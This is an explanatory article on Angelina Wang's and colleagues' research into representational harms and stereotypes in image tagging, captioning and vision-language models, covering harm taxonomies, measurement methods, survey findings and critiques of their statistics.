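# Angelina Wang on representational harms and stereotypes in machine learning

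## What representational harm is and how Wang and her co-authors classify it

Angelina Wang is a computer scientist at Cornell Tech who studies how machine learning systems misrepresent social groups and how researchers might measure the resulting harm. She interned at Microsoft Research during her doctorate at Princeton, which she completed in 2024, and spent a year at Stanford before joining Cornell in 2025. Much of her work concerns representational harm, which occurs when a system's outputs portray a social group less favourably and so affect its social standing. Software that tags a photo of a female doctor as *nurse* is a standard example.

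Three of Wang's papers deal directly with representational harm. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022), Wang, Solon Barocas, Kristen Laird and Hanna Wallach looked for such harm in the one-sentence captions that software writes for photographs. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), Jared Katzman, Wang, Morgan Scheuerman, Su Lin Blodgett, Laird, Wallach and Barocas sorted the harm into types, using image tagging as their case. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (2024), Wang, the psychologist Xuechunzi Bai, Barocas and Blodgett ran surveys and experiments on how people react to stereotyped errors.

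Throughout this work, Wang and her co-authors ask whether a pattern in a system's output that looks like a stereotype harms anyone, and if so, whom and how. A stereotype is an over-generalised belief about a social group. The tagging and captioning papers add that it reproduces a harmful social hierarchy. This makes harm part of the definition, so anyone who wants to find out whether stereotyped outputs do harm has to leave that part out.

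### Harm without a lost job or loan

*The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Wallach, introduced the distinction between representational harm and allocational harm. In allocational harm, a system unfairly denies members of a group opportunities or resources such as jobs or loans, as a biased hiring filter does. Safiya Noble documented a case of representational harm, in which a search engine returned pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". Such results don't directly deny anyone a job. Crawford also gave a keynote on the distinction that year. According to a summary in the online guide *bias i*, allocational harms are immediate, discrete and easy to count, while representational harms are long-term, diffuse and hard to formalise.

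Researchers measured representational harms even though they are hard to formalise. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on "bias" in systems that process text and found that the papers rarely explained what was harmful about the behaviour they measured, to whom, or why. No moral concern was apparent in 32% of the papers, which often focused on system performance instead, and 16% gave only vague motives or none. Allocational harm was among the motives of 21%, but only four papers proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. A typical paper measured stereotyped associations between words and then speculated that a downstream CV filter might act on them.

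Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to explain their moral reasoning and to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right, since language helps keep social hierarchies in place. The request is reasonable, but if a stereotyped output can do harm without anyone losing a job or being denied a loan, it is much less clear what would count as evidence of that harm.

### Four types of harm to groups

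Katzman and colleagues extended the complaint to image tagging, where they found the same vagueness. A tagging system attaches words to a picture so that, for example, people can search a photo library or a blind user can hear what the picture contains. Unlike object recognition, which tries to list every object in view, tagging picks out what is salient, usually for a human reader, so the choice of tags expresses a view of what and who in the picture matters.

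Wang and her co-authors hold that a tagger does representational harm when it helps reproduce a hierarchy that casts some groups as inferior. This harms the group's standing and therefore all its members, presumably including those who never see the tag. They describe four types of representational harm and allow that there may be others.

Reifying a social group means treating it as natural, fixed or objective. A gender classifier that sorts every face into *man* or *woman* does this even if it makes no mistakes, because it is built on the assumptions that gender is visible in the face and that there are only two genders.

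Stereotyping can work in two directions. A system that outputs group tags may learn to connect an activity with a group, so that it tags a woman on a snowboard as a man. A system that outputs other tags may learn to connect looks with a role, so that long hair makes *nurse* more likely. In a less obvious form of stereotyping, every tag is correct, but the system tags men with their professions and women with details of their appearance.

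Demeaning a group means suggesting that its members deserve less respect. In the notorious case, Google Photos tagged an image of Black people as *gorillas*. The tag and the picture were a problem only in combination, because racists have long made that comparison. Tagging a religious group's wedding clothes as *costume* is a milder example.

Erasing happens when a system fails to recognise a group or parts of its identity. A tagger that does not apply *person* to people in hijabs erases Muslims. Tagging a march of women suffragists as *people*, *walking* and *street* is a subtler case, because it erases the reason they were marching.

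The gorilla and nurse cases are false positives, meaning errors in which a system reports something that is not in the image. Harm can also occur without a false positive, as with the suffragist picture, whose three tags are all true. And some false positives are harmless. A tagger that reports an apple where there is only a pear lowers nobody's standing. Counting errors can therefore, at best, suggest where to look for harm.

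### Why self-identification moved

Tagging systems often assign people to groups by appearance without asking them. In the captioning paper, Wang and colleagues include this denial of the opportunity to self-identify in their list of five types of representational harm. They took the list from a 2021 workshop version of the taxonomy that Wang did not co-write. The 2023 version, to which she and Katzman contributed equally, has four types, with self-identification as a separate concern.

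The change follows from the definition. If representational harm concerns the standing of groups, then a classifier that tags a non-binary person as *man* causes a separate harm to that individual, who may feel deprived of part of their autonomy. Katzman and colleagues still connect the two kinds of harm, because a pattern of such cases can produce all four group harms. The pattern reifies the idea that group membership is visible, and the visual cues that the system relies on can carry stereotypes. Misgendering people demeans them, and the lack of a tag for non-binary people erases them. Group tags can also make people more visible and expose them to surveillance, violence or the loss of a job, and losing a job is an allocational harm.

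### Five ways to measure, and what a number leaves open

Katzman and colleagues then reviewed the quantitative methods that researchers had proposed for testing the "fairness" of image tagging. They found five families of methods, and stereotyping can appear in all of them.

| Family | What the researcher does | How stereotyping could show up |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Searches for tags, images or pairings already known to be problematic | *boyish* and *girly* are among the available tags |
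| Distribution | Compares how often each tag goes to images of different groups | Profession tags go more often to men, appearance tags to women |
| Performance | Compares accuracy between groups | *doctor* is more accurate on images of men |
| Perturbation | Changes one aspect of an image and checks whether the tags change | Standardised headshots of male and female politicians get different tags |
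| Internals | Examines what the model has learned, or which part of an image drove a tag | The model was focusing on a truck when it wrongly applied *man* |

Each family of tests is based on a different idea of what counts as a problem. An incidence test requires someone to list the bad tags and pairings beforehand, and no list will be complete. Under a distribution test, a gap between groups is a problem even when every tag is correct. A performance test is based on the premise that the system should work equally well for everyone.

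Researchers use perturbation and internals tests to look for causes. In perturbation tests, they have photographed the same person with and without a wig, or used software to generate faces that differ in chosen characteristics. Such tests can also remove grounds for suspecting a system. If a gap in accuracy between groups shrinks once the researcher removes partly hidden faces from the data, those faces probably explain the gap. A common tool for internals tests is the saliency map, which highlights the regions of an image that mattered most for a tag. Researchers can also test whether a model that should never output gender has nevertheless learned to represent it.

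So five quite different findings can all be evidence of stereotyping. Similar findings can also be evidence of different harms, even within the distribution family. If gender tags vary with hair length, the harm is reifying. If profession tags go mostly to men, it is stereotyping. If white people get the tag *beautiful* more often than other racial groups do, it is demeaning. If dishes from the Global North get their own names and dishes from the Global South get only *food*, it is erasing. The arithmetic is much the same each time, so a researcher who reports only a gap in tag frequencies has not told anyone which harm the gap is supposed to show.

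Most performance tests reward accuracy, but a high score can also be a sign of harm. For Katzman and colleagues, a system that appears to apply gender tags perfectly is evidence of reifying, because nobody can tell gender from appearance perfectly. They recommend naming the harm of interest explicitly and using several measures for it. They ran none of these tests in the paper, and their mapping of measures to harms consists of illustrations, some from earlier research. The mapping shows that a given measure could bear on a given harm, but it doesn't show whether the harm occurs or how severe it is.

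### When remedies conflict

Distinguishing the types also shows that fixing one harm can cause another. The obvious remedy for reifying social groups is to delete the tags that name them, but a developer who does this cannot also use the obvious remedy for erasing those groups, which is to add such tags and apply them correctly.

Likewise, deleting the tags for objects that matter to a group's identity prevents demeaning mistakes but also erases the group. Filters have this side effect too. When the blogging platform Tumblr banned "adult content", it also removed posts from queer and sex-positive communities.

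Katzman and colleagues also doubt that equalising tags across groups is a safe fix for stereotyping. If a developer forces images of Black football players and white football players to receive the same mix of tags, any stereotyped difference disappears. But so does any difference that reflects what the players have lived through because of their race, which is a form of erasure.

A system's purpose can settle some of these conflicts. The developers of a tagger for a social media platform might drop risky tags, because a demeaning label in public is worse than a missing one. The developers of a tagger that writes alt text, which screen readers speak aloud to blind and low-vision users, might keep those tags, since these users may have no other way to learn what was left out. Wang and her co-authors say only that use can "at least partially" decide such conflicts, and the caution seems right,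 because a general-purpose tagger may serve both audiences.

### In a group's standing or in people's heads

All of this assumes that the harm lies in a group's position in society. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, think that leaves out too much. They surveyed existing definitions and called most of them "behaviorist" because they focus on observable conduct and overlook what happens in the mind of the person exposed. They extend representational harm to changes in thought, feeling and emotion that may injure an individual. In one of their examples, an algorithm rates a loan applicant as a credit risk, but the applicant gets the loan anyway. The applicant has lost no resources, but Chien and Danks would still count it as a harm if the rating is wrong and makes the applicant think less of themselves.

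Chien and Danks also point out that psychologists already have instruments for this, such as the Social Phobia Inventory for social anxiety. In their case study, a user asks ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and gets a list of men. A girl who plays might conclude that the sport has little room for her, and a questionnaire on perceived competence could in principle detect the change. They did not run one, and they acknowledge that it would be difficult. Someone would have to question users before and after a conversation, perhaps follow them for years, and then show that the conversation caused the change.

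The label "behaviorist" fits the tagging taxonomy only loosely, because Katzman and colleagues say that tags affect what people believe about a group and that the group's standing suffers as a result. They treat these beliefs as a route to harm, whereas Chien and Danks count a damaging change in one person's mind as harm in itself. Chien and Danks make a stronger criticism when they argue that definitions of this kind leave it unclear whether an output causes inequality or merely reflects it. Katzman and colleagues assert, but do not show, that tags help to reproduce hierarchies. Evidence on that point has to come from studying people, as Wang did in later experiments.

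In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), again including Wallach, tried to combine both views in one scheme. Speech act theory, founded by the philosopher J. L. Austin, separates the words of an utterance from the act a speaker performs with them and from the effects that follow. For example, someone who says the words "Can you pass the salt?" is making a request, and the effect may be that another person passes it. When the theory is applied to AI, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts, and the representational harm is an effect, namely that a harmful social hierarchy becomes more entrenched.

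The scheme yields tighter definitions. A stereotyping act presents the members of a group as like one another and unlike outsiders, and treats some trait, which may be flattering, as the mark of a genuine member. A demeaning act sets a group apart and disempowers it without treating any trait as the mark of a genuine member. An erasing act disregards differences that matter. On this reading, Chien and Danks listed effects while Katzman, Wang and their co-authors listed mostly acts, so the two lists complement each other. Corvi and colleagues also reclassify reifying as a consequence of the other three acts. They reverse the link to self-identification as well, arguing that a system denies people the chance to identify themselves by characterising them as members of a group, and that this denial does not itself lead to stereotyping.

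Corvi and colleagues hold that entrenchment occurs when the system produces an output, while changes in anyone's beliefs or feelings may come then or later. This implies that a stereotyping output does harm by definition, whatever its readers go on to think. That should concern an empiricist, because no experiment could show otherwise. Their scheme also covers only language, one output at a time, so it would need adapting to handle tags that are harmless individually but skewed in their distribution.

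Researchers still do not agree on terms. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) finds no consensus on a taxonomy and notes that work on generative AI often counts quality-of-service problems, where a system works worse for some people, as representational harm. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, put the two under separate headings. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) considers individuals rather than groups, and looks for harm in the descriptions of them that a decision system takes as input.

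Two researchers in Wang's department, Engelmann and Susser (2026), defend the group view more fully in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*. They build on the tagging taxonomy and borrow the political philosopher Nancy Fraser's standard of "parity of participation", which social arrangements meet when they let people deal with one another as peers. They argue that an output wrongs a group when it undermines that parity, even if the output is accurate. For example, they say that image searches that returned mostly men for "doctors" and mostly women for "nurses" were more or less accurate about the US workforce at the time, but arguably still pushed women towards lower status. They think people have to debate in public whether a search engine should therefore show a more equal world than the real one, because no metric can answer that question.

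## Measuring harm in the captions a system writes

A year before the final taxonomy of tagging harms appeared, Wang and colleagues tried to measure such harms in captions. They used the captioning system VinVL as a test case, but stress that their aim was to develop measures, not to audit the system. They looked only for harm to the people in the pictures, not to the people who read the captions.

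### How a caption differs from a set of tags

A captioning system describes what is most salient in a picture. Given a photo of a kitchen, it may mention only the wooden cabinets and black appliances. The 2022 paper contrasts this with tagging, which it says attempts to identify everything in view. The taxonomy by Katzman and colleagues treats tagging as selective too, but the 2022 paper notes that in practice taggers often just output their highest-confidence tags.

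Captions also differ from tags in two clearer ways. A caption contains every part of speech and attaches its adjectives and verbs to particular people or things, which tags rarely do. A captioning system can also use any word, while a tagger is limited to a fixed list that someone can inspect beforehand.

All this gives a system more ways to treat groups differently. It might mention a paintbrush only when a light-skinned person is holding it, or begin a sentence with *A woman* and complete it with a stereotype, whatever the picture shows.

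### Four descriptions of the same picture

Wang and colleagues ran VinVL, which then held the top leaderboard score for captioning, on images from two popular datasets. VinVL combines a vision model, which turns a picture into visual features and labels, with a language model, which uses these to write a caption word by word. The images included 17,360 from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of Flickr photos with five captions each, written by crowdworkers, and 14,560 from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with one caption each, taken from the alt text. The alt-text captions vary widely in quality, and one reads "make a recipe that will please the whole family".

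For each COCO photo, the researchers compared four descriptions, which they call stages: human labels, the vision model's labels, human captions and the system's captions. Conceptual Captions has no human labels, so it allows fewer comparisons. To make captions comparable with labels, they used software to break each caption into objects, attributes and relationships. They then matched each word to a concept in WordNet, a database that groups words with the same meaning.

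A researcher can see a demeaning word in a caption alone, but can detect other harms only by treating one stage as ground truth for another. The choice of ground truth helps locate the source. A harm found by comparing the system's captions with the human labels could come from the human captions or the system. If the comparison is with the vision model's labels, the vision model cannot be the cause, so the harm comes from the human captions or the language model. If the comparison is with the human captions, the harm must come from the system as a whole. Depending on the source, a developer might collect new human captions or change one of the models.

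The method cannot detect faults in whatever the researcher treats as ground truth. If crowdworkers call women *girls* and the system copies them, comparing its captions with the human ones will not reveal the problem.

### Words that should not be there

Wang and her co-authors suspected that stereotypes might explain some of the wrong words in a system's captions. If the caption for a photo of a Black person mentions a gun that isn't there, a racial stereotype is the likely reason. They counted three kinds of wrong word. Some name things a picture cannot show, such as a person's mood or occupation. Others are too specific, like *apple* where the human labels give only *fruit*. The rest are hallucinations, which name something a picture could show but this one doesn't.

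Since many wrong words have nothing to do with stereotypes, the researchers scored each word by how strongly it goes with a social group:

score = the maximum, over all groups, of P(group, word) − P(group) × P(word)

P(group, word) is the probability that the group and the word occur together, and the product is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. Suppose 40% of images show women, 5% involve the word *oven*, and 3% have both. If women and ovens were unrelated, 2% (0.4 × 0.05) would have both. The score is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. The researchers kept words that scored above 0.005, so *oven* would stay. They then ranked the remaining errors by false positive rate, to put systematic errors ahead of one-offs, and left the final judgement to a human reader.

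This threshold excludes rare words. A word and a group cannot occur together more often than the word occurs at all, so a word with a probability below 0.005 can never pass. In a set of 17,360 images, that excludes any word that occurs in fewer than 87, even if all of those images show the same group. For the same reason, it excludes any group that appears in less than 0.5% of images. The score could therefore miss a rare word like *gun*, however closely it is associated with race, and could leave out small minorities entirely. The score also rests on the assumption that a strong statistical link tends to mark a stereotype, which Wang later tested by asking people.

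The system wrongly included at least one word in 11,328 of the COCO captions (65%) and 11,539 of the Conceptual Captions ones (79%). In COCO, 68% of the cases were hallucinations, 23% were things a picture cannot show and 9% were too specific. Wang and colleagues rightly call the totals overinclusive upper bounds. The totals appear to include any word of the three kinds, whether or not it scored above the threshold. They also count some acceptable words as errors. For example, WordNet treats *street* as a kind of *road*, so a caption that mentions a street can count as too specific.

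The higher figure for Conceptual Captions may partly reflect its weaker ground truth. The researchers had no human labels for this dataset, so they checked the system's captions against human captions, which leave out most of what is in a picture. If the system correctly mentioned a tree that the human writer had left out, the tree could count as a hallucination.

### Dresses and ties

Like a tag, a caption can be accurate and still follow a stereotype. With captions, this happens when the system mentions an object more readily for one group than for another. To test for this, the 2022 study used existing labels for the skin tone and perceived gender of the largest person in each photo. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) had collected those labels by asking crowdworkers to label people in COCO photos.

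For each of the 500 most common types of object, the researchers took the photos that contained it and recorded whether the system's caption mentioned it. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much the person's group predicted a mention, controlling for the size and position of the objects in the photo. They repeated this up to 1,000 times, each time on a random 70% of the photos, and used the results to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the effect of the group. The interval excluded zero for 23 types of object when they compared genders and for 20 when they compared skin tones. For instance, when a photo contained a dress, the caption was less likely to mention it if the person was labelled male, and when a photo contained a tie, the caption was less likely to mention it if the person was labelled female.

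However, if no object type really differed between groups, 500 tests with a 5% error rate would still flag about 25, and the paper describes no correction for running so many tests. The comparison is rough because the intervals come from repeatedly splitting the same photos. Overlapping selections resemble one another more than new sets of photos would, which tends to make the intervals too narrow and could push the number of false alarms above 25. But the researchers fitted regressions only where enough of the splits contained both mentions and omissions, so they may have run fewer than 500 tests.

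Totals of 23 and 20 are therefore weak evidence that the captions treat groups differently. The differences for *dress* and *tie* are believable, but confirming them would take a new set of photos. They also might not involve a stereotype. In some examples, the person wearing the dress was in the background behind a man, and the authors concede that the system was perhaps right not to mention it.

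### Demeaning captions, by people and by software

Wang and colleagues measured demeaning in four ways. First, they searched captions for words on lists of demeaning terms. Because many words have several senses, they gave a range as well as an estimate. The estimate counts a word if its most common sense is on a list, the lower bound counts it only if every sense is, and the upper bound counts it if any sense is. Second, they looked for four harms that depend on context: calling Black men *boys*, calling women *girls*, calling Black people animals, and wrongly mentioning a weapon when describing a picture of a Black person. Third, they looked for *female* used as a noun for a woman. The fourth measure, which is not in the table, concerns people a caption fails to mention.

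| Captions containing | COCO, human | COCO, system | Conceptual Captions, human | Conceptual Captions, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed demeaning words (range) | 58 (13 to 2,492) | 0 (0 to 977) | 37 (11 to 662) | 28 (7 to 613) |
| Context-dependent harms | 178 | 27 | Used as ground truth | 45 |
| *Female* as a noun | 33 | 0 | 9 | No count given |

The paper labels both human figures in the first row "COCO", but the 37 seems to belong to Conceptual Captions. The wide ranges show that the estimates depend heavily on which sense of a word the researcher assumes. A match on the list does not always demean a social group. For example, one of the 28 system captions describes "a crazy clown".

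The human captions did worse than the system's in every comparison that can be made from the table. The authors suggest this is because VinVL writes less varied captions than people do. The COCO comparison is also uneven, because each photo has five human captions and only one from the system. Dividing the 178 human cases by five gives about 36, not far above the system's 27. Most of the context-dependent cases were women called *girls*, perhaps because the datasets contain many more pictures of women than of Black people.

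To see whether captions overlook people, the researchers took COCO photos in which people filled more than a tenth of the frame and counted how often the system's caption mentioned no people. The rates for people with darker and lighter skin differed by .0113 ± .0157, or about one percentage point. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. In the human captions, the gap was .0003 ± .0069. The system's gap was larger, so the researchers suggest that the system may be amplifying the harm. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between the two gaps is about .011 ± .017 if the estimates are treated as independent, and that interval also includes zero.

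Other researchers have looked more directly for bias amplification, in which a model exaggerates a link in its training data. Zhao and her co-authors found stronger biases in modern captioning systems than in older ones. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, argue that many measures of amplification work only for classification and don't account for a caption's meaning. They also want to measure its direction, since a system could add a knife to the caption because the picture shows a man, or write *man* because the picture shows a knife.

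### Where the assumptions failed

The 2022 paper reports its own mistakes more openly than most. Its software read *pop* as a word for father, and so reported that the captioning system had left out a person when the human caption had mentioned nobody. It would also take *controller*, which usually means a gaming device, for an accountant. Another human caption mentioned the person who had posted the picture, so the system appeared to have missed someone who was not in it. An abstract painting could be interpreted in so many ways that no caption could serve as the correct one.

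The group labels record how crowdworkers perceived a stranger's gender, with only two options, and WordNet lacks words such as *non-binary*. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using these labels may have erased and mislabelled people, which is one of the harms they set out to measure.

They found no particularly surprising harms, but they point out that a dataset can reveal nothing about scenes it does not contain. They would like people whom such systems have harmed, or could harm, to help design the measures.

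### Tests on newer models

Captioning is now one of many tasks that vision-language models can do, which take pictures and text together and answer in free text. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) had six of these models caption 2,130 COCO photos, half of men and half of women, and counted the captions that got the gender wrong. The error rates for men and women differed by less than two percentage points in every model.

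The same models did much worse, however, when they had to choose between *his* and *her* in phrases such as "the doctor and his/her patient". MiniCPM's error rate was 45 percentage points higher for pictures of women than for pictures of men, while Phi-3.5's was 36 points higher for pictures of men. The scoring may partly explain the difference between the two tasks, since a caption that says *person* counts as correct, whereas the pronoun test forces a choice. Even within captioning, three of the six models showed a small bias in the opposite direction on a second dataset. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a diagnosis from a single dataset or task can mislead.

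In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) also found that forcing a choice changed the results. They generated pictures of faceless figures in 15 occupations and asked four models what the person was doing. Three almost never mentioned gender, while the fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did and usually chose male. When the researchers asked the models to guess the person's gender, all four mostly answered *male*, even for many jobs that women usually do. The models called 88% to 97% of hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women.

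A search for stereotypes would miss this pattern, because a male hairdresser goes against the stereotype. The pattern looks more like erasure, since women disappear even from occupations in which they are the majority. The researchers also examined the models' internal activations and found that for some occupations, such as babysitter, the activations leaned female even when the models answered *male*.

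Comparing groups can also hide errors that a model makes at similar rates for every group. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, showed eight models 1,505 photos of faces and asked questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Many of the questions, such as whether the person was a nurse or a doctor, could not be answered from the picture, so the right response was "cannot tell". Llama-3.2-Vision gave some other answer 99% of the time, but the gap between groups was only 0.7 percentage points, the smallest of any model. A test that measured only that gap would have ranked it first. These errors resemble the 2022 category of words for things that a picture cannot show, and Khazaie and colleagues treat them as failures whether or not their rates differ between groups.

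Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, asked 15 models to describe a person in a picture, then asked again about the same picture after adding that the person might have a disability. In one illustration, an office worker in a calm, tidy room becomes "withdrawn and tense" once the prompt mentions mental health. Another language model compared the two descriptions and found unsupported inferences in from 3% of cases for GPT-4o, which often declined to give a full description, to 94% for Gemma-3-4B. It flagged stereotypes much less often, in at most about 10% of cases. Because the second prompt suggests a disability, these rates show how readily a model follows a suggestion and may overstate how often it would write such things unprompted.

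Some researchers still code captions by hand. Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025), in *‘We can see a savage’*, collected more than 3,800 captions that the image generator Midjourney wrote for 100 archival pictures of "human zoos", exhibitions where Europeans and Americans displayed colonised people. Drawing on the history of the exhibitions, they found cultural erasure in 54.5% of the captions, infantilisation in 26.8% and dehumanisation in 11.1%. By their definition, "two women walking" is erasure if the women are performing an important cultural practice, which a list of demeaning words would not catch. The pictures were a deliberately extreme set, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often Midjourney does this with other pictures.

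Most of the models in the four vision-language studies are fairly small ones that anyone can download, though a few are commercial systems. It is mostly unknown how the largest current systems would do on the same tests.

### Whether practitioners use such measures

People who evaluate AI products professionally seem to make little use of published measures. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, including Wallach and Blodgett, interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on large language models. No more than two of them used any given published dataset, benchmark or tool, and all 12 had rejected some because they did not fit the system being evaluated. Many built their own tests instead.

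Several interviewees doubted that the published tools measured what they claimed to measure. One had examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many examples merely contained gendered keywords. The same person complained that a tool gives a number but no indication of what level is a problem. Others gave low priority to harms they had no clear way to fix, or faced security rules, licensing terms and a lack of support from their employers.

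The 2022 captioning measures would run into some of the same objections. Several need a human reader, and there is no threshold for deciding whether a count of 27 captions is concerning. But they are tied to a specific harm, unlike many of the tools that practitioners rejected. Harvey and colleagues cannot say how common these difficulties are. Their cold emails to 73 practitioners led to one interview, and they suspect that people who had struggled with the tools were more willing to talk.

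Developers also publish little about how they evaluate their models for bias and representational harm. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, including Wang, scored 186 reports that developers had published with new models, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. The average score for bias and representational harm fell from 1.5 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Outside evaluators reported in far more detail than developers across the social impacts that the team examined. The scores measure how much a report discloses, not the quality of its tests. In an interview for the study, one person at a commercial developer said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate.

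## Which errors people see as stereotypes

The captioning measures work only if someone can say which wrong words follow a stereotype. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, a 2025 conference paper, Wang and colleagues argue that researchers have too often relied on intuition to decide this. They also criticize earlier work because researchers tend to treat errors that fit a stereotype and errors that go against it as equally harmful, and some count any link between a group and an object as a harm. Many also assume that stereotypes hurt people without measuring whether they do.

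Wang and her co-authors used smartphone photo search as their case. Suppose a search for "oven" returns some photos with no oven. If those photos show women, the error is stereotype-reinforcing, because it fits the idea that women belong in the kitchen. If they show men, it is stereotype-violating. If a search for "bowl" wrongly returns photos of women, the error is stereotype-neutral, because bowls are not stereotypically associated with women. All of these errors are false positives. The researchers did not study missed objects separately, since enough wrong photos of women will crowd out the correct photos of men anyway.

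### Handbags, ovens and keyboards

To find out which objects carry a stereotype, Wang and her colleagues recruited 80 online workers in the United States, half of them women and half men. Each person saw 20 of the 80 types of object in COCO and said whether Americans stereotypically link each one with women, men or neither, regardless of their own beliefs. Anyone who identified a stereotype then said whether it was harmful, so an association could count as a stereotype without being harmful.

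More than half of the raters saw a stereotype in 13 of the 80 objects, and nobody saw one in 18. These results conflict with some well-known earlier claims. Jieyu Zhao, Tianlu Wang and colleagues (2017) reported in *Men Also Like Shopping* that a model trained on COCO exaggerated "problematic" links between women and knives, forks and spoons, and between men and keyboards and computer mice. Hardly any raters saw a stereotype in those five objects.

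| Object | Raters who linked it with women | Raters who linked it with men |
|---|---|---|
| Handbag | 21 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Oven | 12 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Cake | 8 of 19 | 1 of 19 |
| Tie | 0 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Knife | 1 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Fork | 1 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Spoon | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Keyboard | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Mouse | 1 of 22 | 0 of 22 |

The panels were small, though. Even if none of 15 raters sees a stereotype in keyboards, the share of people who do could still be nearly a fifth. The oven, the paper's main example, qualified by a single vote, while cake did not qualify although 8 of 19 raters linked it with women. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a 50% threshold favours the majority's view and may miss stereotypes that only a minority recognises. Most of their raters were White (55 of 80), and the recruitment platform let the researchers select only "male" or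 "female" participants.

The researchers repeated the exercise with 120 new people and the 600 types of object in OpenImages, a larger dataset. More than half of the raters saw a stereotype in 249 objects, or 42%, compared with 16% in COCO. Both results support the claim that many objects carry no gender stereotype, but the share evidently depends on what a dataset contains, and OpenImages includes lipstick, brassieres, rifles and wrenches. They also planned for only about ten raters per object, so one or two raters could decide the result for many objects.

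### The reasons people gave

In a second study, Wang and colleagues analysed the same 80 people's written explanations. The most common kind of reason for calling an object a stereotype was descriptive (45%), for example that women are often seen with handbags. Another 22% of the reasons referred to a role or occupation, such as women cooking while men go out to work, and 11% to a trait, such as men lounging lazily in chairs. The rest included reasons based on popular culture (8%), a link through another object (5%), such as a vase suggesting flowers, and a rule about how people should behave (3%).

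People could agree on a stereotype for different reasons. Explanations for linking cats with women included "cat lady", the use of "kitten" and "cougar" for women, and the belief that women prefer cats to dogs. Some raters were clearly reacting to a word rather than an object in a photo. One linked cows with women because "cow" is an insult.

Many people who called a stereotype harmful only repeated that it was a stereotype. In 40% of the other answers, people said the stereotype excludes people from something, as when others look down on a man who cooks dinner. In 26%, they said it confines people to a role, as when women must do the cooking. Both examples come from answers about women and dining tables, so a stereotype about women can also appear to harm men. In another 13%, people mentioned a negative trait, and in 10% they said the stereotype demeans. Almost everyone who saw no harm said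 the association was not negative.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the remedy might depend on why people make the association. If people link women with handbags because they see women carrying them, changing a model's output will do little by itself, and policymakers and others outside machine learning also have a part to play. The percentages are rough because one author sorted all the answers and no second coder checked the categories.

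The researchers also report an apparent difference between women and men over who is harmed. When they named a harmed group, women named women 79% of the time (95% confidence interval 67% to 88%) and men named women 67% of the time (51% to 80%). If the two figures are treated as independent, the gap is about 12 percentage points, give or take 18, which is too uncertain to show that women and men disagree.

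### Statistical links and human judgement

Researchers have often measured bias amplification to identify stereotypes without asking people what they see as stereotypes. Bias amplification occurs when a model exaggerates associations in its training data. In one dataset that Zhao and colleagues used, women were the cooks in 67% of the cooking pictures, and a trained model's predictions raised that share to 84%.

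Zhao and colleagues' metric links each object with whichever gender appears in more than half of the photos containing it, then measures how much that share grows in the model's predictions. But COCO contains about two and a half times as many men as women, so many objects count as male by default. For example, the metric counts ovens as male because men appear in 56% of the relevant oven photos.

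*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) corrected this by accounting for how common each gender is. The probability that a photo shows both a man and an oven is 0.0103, below the 0.0129 expected if the two were unrelated, so the paper's metric links ovens with women. The metric also measures gender's influence on object predictions separately from objects' influence on gender predictions. The model exaggerated the link between men and keyboards when predicting gender, calling people men too often when a keyboard was present, but it reported keyboards too rarely in photos of men.

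At the time, Wang and Russakovsky thought that patterns in the training data could often show which errors were more harmful. Wang could test this with the later surveys. For each metric, she and her co-authors took the 13 COCO objects with the strongest bias and counted how many were among the 13 that people had called stereotypes. They did the same with 249 objects in OpenImages. They also checked whether each metric linked the stereotyped objects with the same gender as people did.

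| Dataset | Metric | Stereotypes found | Expected by chance | Same gender as people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Zhao and colleagues | 7 of 13 (54%) | About 2 (16%) | 10 of 13 |
| COCO | Wang and Russakovsky | 6 of 13 (46%) | About 2 (16%) | 13 of 13 |
| OpenImages | Zhao and colleagues | 124 of 249 (50%) | About 103 (42%) | 141 of 249 |
| OpenImages | Wang and Russakovsky | 120 of 249 (48%) | About 103 (42%) | 153 of 249 |

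The paper does not report how many stereotypes a random pick would find. Picking 13 of the 80 COCO objects at random would find 13 × 13/80, or about two, of the stereotypes on average. For OpenImages the figure is 249 × 249/600, or about 103. The metrics are therefore informative on COCO, where they find about three times as many stereotypes as a random pick. The 2017 study scored only 66 of COCO's objects, and if the comparison did too, a random pick would find nearer 20% of the stereotypes, which changes little. On OpenImages the metrics find only 17 to 21 more than a random pick, and about half of the objects they select are ones that most people did not see as stereotyped. They match people's judgments about the gender 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

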